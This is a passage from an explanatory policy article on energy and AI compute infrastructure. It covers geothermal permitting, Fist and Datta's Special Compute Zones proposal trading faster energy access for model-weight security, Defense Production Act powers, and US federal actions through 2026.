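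Geothermal developers had much less of this help. They often work on federal land, where exploring, drilling and building a plant can each require a separate review. They also have to spend heavily on wells before they know how much heat a site will yield, so banks are reluctant to lend. The proposed remedies are public money for early projects and reviews no heavier than those for oil and gas. In their later work for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta also proposed categorical exclusions to speed up federal financing and the use of defense powers to shorten reviews.

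The government has adopted part of the permitting agenda. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees much of the federal land in the West, used a provision of the debt ceiling deal to borrow exclusions for geothermal exploration from the Forest Service and the Navy. According to *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson 2026), BAAJA includes an exclusion for some geothermal tests, although an exclusion doesn't by itself approve a project.

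### How far the comparison holds

The comparison is strongest on workers and equipment. Fist and Datta report that about 61% of oil and gas workers have skills they could use in geothermal with little retraining. They also estimate that the wells drilled in five major shale regions over five years would have been enough for more than 130 gigawatts of geothermal power. They assume that three wells together produce 10 megawatts, so 130 gigawatts would take about 39,000 wells. There are clearly enough rigs and crews to start, if suitable rock and funding are available.

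Geothermal differs most from shale in how it earns money. A shale well produces much of its oil or gas in the first few years, and the owner can sell it into an existing market. A geothermal well earns revenue slowly and needs a power plant and a grid connection to earn any. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a group of three wells running all year would bring in about $7 million, which has to pay for the wells and their share of the plant. Because investors wait much longer for their returns, a high hurdle rate hurts geothermal more than it hurt shale. This strengthens Datta's case for public finance, but also means copying the shale policies may not be enough.

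Costs have fallen quickly so far, as they did in shale. Fervo, a Houston company that uses the fracturing method, produced 3.5 megawatts at its Project Red pilot in Nevada in 2023. It then began Cape Station, a much larger project in Utah, and reported in early 2024 that the cost per well there had dropped from $9.4 million to $4.8 million over the first few wells. Eavor, a Canadian company that circulates fluid through sealed underground loops instead of fracturing the rock, began supplying electricity from its first commercial plant, in Germany, in late 2025.

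Fervo planned to have the first 100 megawatts of Cape Station running in 2026 and 500 by 2028. The full project would be more than a hundred times the size of the pilot but would supply only a tenth of the power for the 5-gigawatt AI cluster that Fist and Datta had in mind.

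## Energy in exchange for security: the AI compute proposals with Tim Fist

The 5-gigawatt cluster comes from the *Compute in America* reports. Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024), which announced the series, set three goals: to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, to power it with next-generation energy, and to develop technology that protects AI from theft. Brian Potter, who also writes the newsletter Construction Physics, wrote the opening report on how data centers work. Fist and Datta wrote the other two, an October 2024 forecast and the 2025 policy playbook.

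Datta's most likely route to AI was his energy work, since the playbook reuses his arguments about geothermal power, permits and finance. He doesn't explain the move in either of two long interviews about the series, ChinaTalk's *Energy* and the Lawfare podcast *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure* by Frazier, Fist and colleagues (2025). In both interviews, Fist mostly discusses chips and theft, while Datta discusses power plants, investors and the law. A shorter version of the plan, rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, lists only Fist as its author. He may have led on the overall design, though a byline is weak evidence.

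### The forecast

In the October 2024 forecast for the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta started from the computing used to train the most advanced models, which was growing about fivefold a year. A developer can train a larger model on the same cluster by keeping the chips busier or training for longer. Perfect use of the chips would cut the cluster size needed by a factor of 2.5. Training for 14 months instead of about three would cut it by a factor of 4.4, and beyond that a developer would do better to wait for improved chips. Together the two methods would cut it by a factor of 11, but at fivefold annual growth, the computing used for training increases by that much in about 18 months.

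OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on a cluster of 25,000 chips that drew about 30 megawatts. Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters of 2030 to have about a million chips and draw 5 gigawatts, more than 160 times as much power. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly planned a supercomputer of that size for as early as 2028.

Fist and Datta also forecast that AI data centers worldwide could need over 130 gigawatts more power by 2030, while US generation would grow by only 30. The 130-gigawatt figure assumes that chip production keeps growing by 50% a year, and it is the highest of five estimates in their appendix. The lowest, from Goldman Sachs, was 20 gigawatts. Because the comparison is between global demand and US supply, it shows that the United States couldn't host all the growth without building much more generation, but not that it faced a shortage of 100 gigawatts.

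They concluded that, on this path, most new AI capacity would have to go abroad. So far the United States has kept its lead. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the US share of the world's high-performance AI compute at around 75% in 2025. They expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026.

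It is too early to tell whether the forecast of cluster size is correct. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 chips on more than 200 megawatts, or roughly 4% of 5 gigawatts. Fist told Frazier and colleagues that he expected a single training cluster to need at least 1 gigawatt by 2027.

Companies kept building in the United States partly by generating power on site, "behind the meter", as Fist and Datta had recommended, instead of waiting years for a grid connection. Fist and Datta were right about the bottleneck, but they seem to have underestimated how far companies could get around it without a new federal program.

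### The trade

The playbook for the Institute for Progress begins with the theft of AI models. Running a model costs much less than training it, so a foreign government that stole one would get most of the benefit for little money. Fist and Datta argue that AI companies spend too little on preventing theft because they are racing each other. A company that paid for protection against the best state hackers would fall behind a rival that didn't. Fist said on Frazier and colleagues' podcast that companies would always choose being ahead over being the most secure but six months behind.

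These companies are short of energy above all, and the government controls some of the delays in getting it. Fist and Datta therefore want the government to offer faster access to energy in return for stronger security. That access would make up for what a company spends on security, so the spending would no longer put it at a disadvantage.

Special Compute Zones are the places where this trade would happen. They are regions where developers of clusters of at least 5 gigawatts would get faster permits and help with energy finance. Training can take place far from users, so the government could choose federal land, retiring coal plants or areas with good geothermal resources. Fist and Datta proposed five actions that the Trump administration could take without waiting for Congress:

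1. Appoint a "czar" to coordinate the agencies and deal with the companies.
2. Review federal land and existing energy sites, including coal plants whose grid connections a new plant could reuse.
3. Use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to put data center equipment first in line, lend to power projects and shorten environmental reviews.
4. Create categorical exclusions from NEPA so that federal loans can pay for early work sooner.
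5. Require stronger security, using existing federal standards as a baseline, and have government agencies help test defenses, screen staff and protect shipments.

The fourth action addresses the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, which must wait for the full environmental review before it pays out a loan. A nuclear developer may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, licensing and early orders before then. Some of that work, such as design, doesn't disturb any land. An exclusion would let the office pay in stages and share the loss if the project failed.

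Fist and Datta cite good evidence that AI companies weren't ready for state hackers. A 2024 RAND study found that protecting models would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. It is harder to show that competition is the reason. As Fist and Datta also say, companies may simply lack the expertise, in which case faster access to energy would help only if the government also gave direct assistance.

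A zone would also protect only part of the system. Fist and Datta expect companies to train models in large remote clusters and then run them in smaller data centers near users, so copies of the models would leave the zone. Fist told ChinaTalk that companies would probably use their best models internally first, and that fewer places would need protection at that stage. He expects thieves to get the models eventually but thinks delaying them is worthwhile. The host, Jordan Schneider, worried about strict background checks because American labs depend on researchers from China.

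### Gaps in Biden's order

President Biden issued an order in January 2025 with much the same trade. It opened Defense and Energy department sites to AI data centers and set security requirements for developers. Ben Della Rocca, who led the work on it at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that building on these sites avoids many state and local land-use rules but adds federal ones. Fist and Datta had suggested their zones less than three months earlier, at the end of the October forecast. Della Rocca doesn't say whether the order drew on their proposal.

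Fist and Datta thought the order lacked an adequate plan for the environmental reviews required on federal land and for the shortage of gas turbines. It required clean energy and accepted gas only with carbon capture, which they thought would take too long. They also thought its security requirements were too weak to stop the most capable attackers.

Fist argued that developers needed gas to meet the order's target of gigawatt-scale sites in about two years. But the playbook says a large, efficient gas plant takes at least three years to build. His argument works better for smaller turbines, which can arrive sooner. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used them in Tennessee.

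### Fifteen hundred wells

Fist and Datta saw gas as the main short-term answer and geothermal as one of the most promising replacements. They assume each set of three wells would produce 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 500 sets, or 1,500 wells. Datta told ChinaTalk that American shale drillers had, on several occasions, drilled that many new wells in a single year.

Drilling 1,500 wells over five years means drilling about six a week. At the $4.8 million per well that Fervo reported in early 2024, this would cost about $7.2 billion, not including the power plants. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year could afford it. But the calculation assumes that every set of wells delivers its 10 megawatts, which nobody had shown at that scale. Della Rocca thought next-generation geothermal would become realistic mainly after 2028 and expected conventional geothermal to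 help before then.

### Why companies don't just pay for power

Electricity is such a small part of the cost that it isn't obvious why AI companies need the government's help to get it. Fist and Datta put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity for that chip costs about $552 a year, which is where their figure of 5% comes from. Both have also used figures closer to 10% in public, but even then a company could pay double for power without much trouble.

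In *Compute in America*, a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Datta (2025) answered that putting up the capital for power plants would "blow their costs up". Suppliers can sell electricity cheaply because they spread the cost of a plant over many years. A company that builds its own plant pays up front and may not need it for long. The playbook cites estimates that a gas plant takes 9 to 17 years to pay for itself, while the chips last about four. When the company replaces them, it may prefer a new site with cheaper power.

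Time also matters more than the price of power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center in the United States and found that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million over its life, while doubling electricity prices would cost $441 million. They relied mostly on public data, so the exact amounts are uncertain. If the cost of delay rises in proportion to size, a one-year delay to a 5-gigawatt cluster would cost over $27 billion. A company would accept a lot of security spending to avoid that delay.

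The same findings weaken the case for public finance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce money on such a lucrative industry. Companies are also getting power sooner by generating it on site, which can save a year or more. xAI's Tennessee site, for example, uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. A company that can do this on private land has little reason to accept federal security rules. The government has more to offer the largest clusters, because on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts but becomes difficult at several gigawatts.

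### The Defense Production Act

The DPA lets the president put defense-related orders first, under Title I, and finance the production of needed goods. Datta's example was GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, which he said could be sold out past 2030. (Phillips-Robins and colleagues later reported that it had sold out through 2028.) If the president declared AI a defense priority, the company would have to fill orders for data centers first. A data center could then get turbines sooner, but this wouldn't by itself increase production, so other customers would wait longer.

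The proposed use of Title III, which covers loans and purchases, is legally bolder. The president can use its lending power "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta think this wording probably lets the government shorten or waive NEPA reviews, and may let it override local zoning and state environmental rules. They admit that this would break with practice, because DPA projects have always needed NEPA reviews, which federal regulations require.

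Datta said on Frazier and colleagues' podcast that he thought courts would uphold this reading. Judges have tended to respect such clauses in national security cases, where the president already has broad powers. He cited Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, a 2019 case about how much power Congress can delegate, but lower courts don't have to follow a dissent. Opponents could also argue that a clause about government lending is a weak basis for suspending environmental law. Datta had made a similar point in the debt limit dispute.

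Datta told ChinaTalk that the aim was to streamline procedure, not to escape environmental rules, and that agencies might still carry out reviews. The playbook goes further, recommending an Endangered Species Act exemption that would let a project proceed regardless of its effect on a species. It also recommends withholding reviews of classified projects from the public, partly because this would make it harder for opponents to sue.

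Della Rocca warned that going beyond the law could backfire. Opponents would sue, and a court could stop construction while it heard the case, so careful compliance might be faster. Schneider raised the danger of corruption and asked what would stop a president from giving all the turbines to an ally.

Datta answered that officials should win political support before they use an aggressive power, even if they are sure it is legal. The DPA was due for renewal, which Congress usually handles with bipartisan support. He suggested using the renewal to approve money and powers for AI energy and to add safeguards. This was cautious advice from a lawyer who often looks for ways to act without Congress, and following it would also have put the plan on firmer legal ground.

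### Gas, electricity bills and neighbors

The reliance on gas is the plan's main environmental weakness. Gas turbines emit carbon dioxide and also nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point to a gas plant that Google is building for a Texas data center, which could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. They suggest reserving fast reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy.

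Fist and Datta reply that the alternative to gas may be coal. Owners planned to retire 74 American coal plants, with 35 gigawatts of capacity, by the end of 2029, and demand from data centers could keep them open. This is a good defense of gas where it replaces coal, but a weaker one where a developer could use solar power and batteries. Fist expects gas to become obsolete within about ten years. If he's right, investors could lose money on new gas plants, or they may push to keep them running.

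Data centers also meet resistance from neighbors and electricity customers. Datta regards some of it as ordinary opposition to building, but he accepts that data centers can raise other people's bills. Zones on federal land would avoid much local control, but they would not settle who pays for new power plants and power lines. Patel (2026) reports in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that by July 2026 the issue had drawn in state regulators, consumer advocates and politicians from both parties.

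### What Washington adopted

The Trump administration took up several parts of the agenda. On July 23, 2025, the president signed an order to speed up permits for data centers, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025).

The administration also used the DPA for energy. In September 2026, Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use some of the act's energy powers (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026). The next month, the Energy Department drew on DPA money to get more from the power grid (Boudreau, 2026, *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*). Days later, Trump determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense and invoked the act to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).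 These decisions make it easier to argue that power for AI also counts as national defense, but their stated targets were oil and the grid, not AI clusters.

Security policy developed separately. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 directive told agencies to protect advanced AI models and their data centers from foreign adversaries and to work more closely with AI companies. There is little sign that the administration made faster permits or energy money depend on a developer's security. Instead, it publicly asked data center companies to promise not to shift grid costs onto other customers' electricity bills. In July 2026 it expanded that pledge, and Congress began work on similar protections in law.

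Another security measure may have made building harder. Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reports that Trump took these steps in August 2026. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* said that complying with the order could make power projects slower and more expensive. Electricity supply was still tight that October, when a federal emergency order let a power distributor move large customers onto backup supplies if necessary. That order could apply to data centers, according to Combs (2026) in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*.

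The permitting law of December 2026 leaves the government with less leverage over AI companies. It shortens the time for lawsuits against projects in general, so AI companies get part of what the zones would have offered without promising anything in return. It also makes permits harder to revoke, which weakens one way to punish a company that takes the benefits and neglects security. Loans and grants would give the government more control, because it can pay in stages. As a precedent, the playbook cites the CHIPS Act, which lets the Commerce Department take back subsidies from semiconductor companies that break their security conditions.
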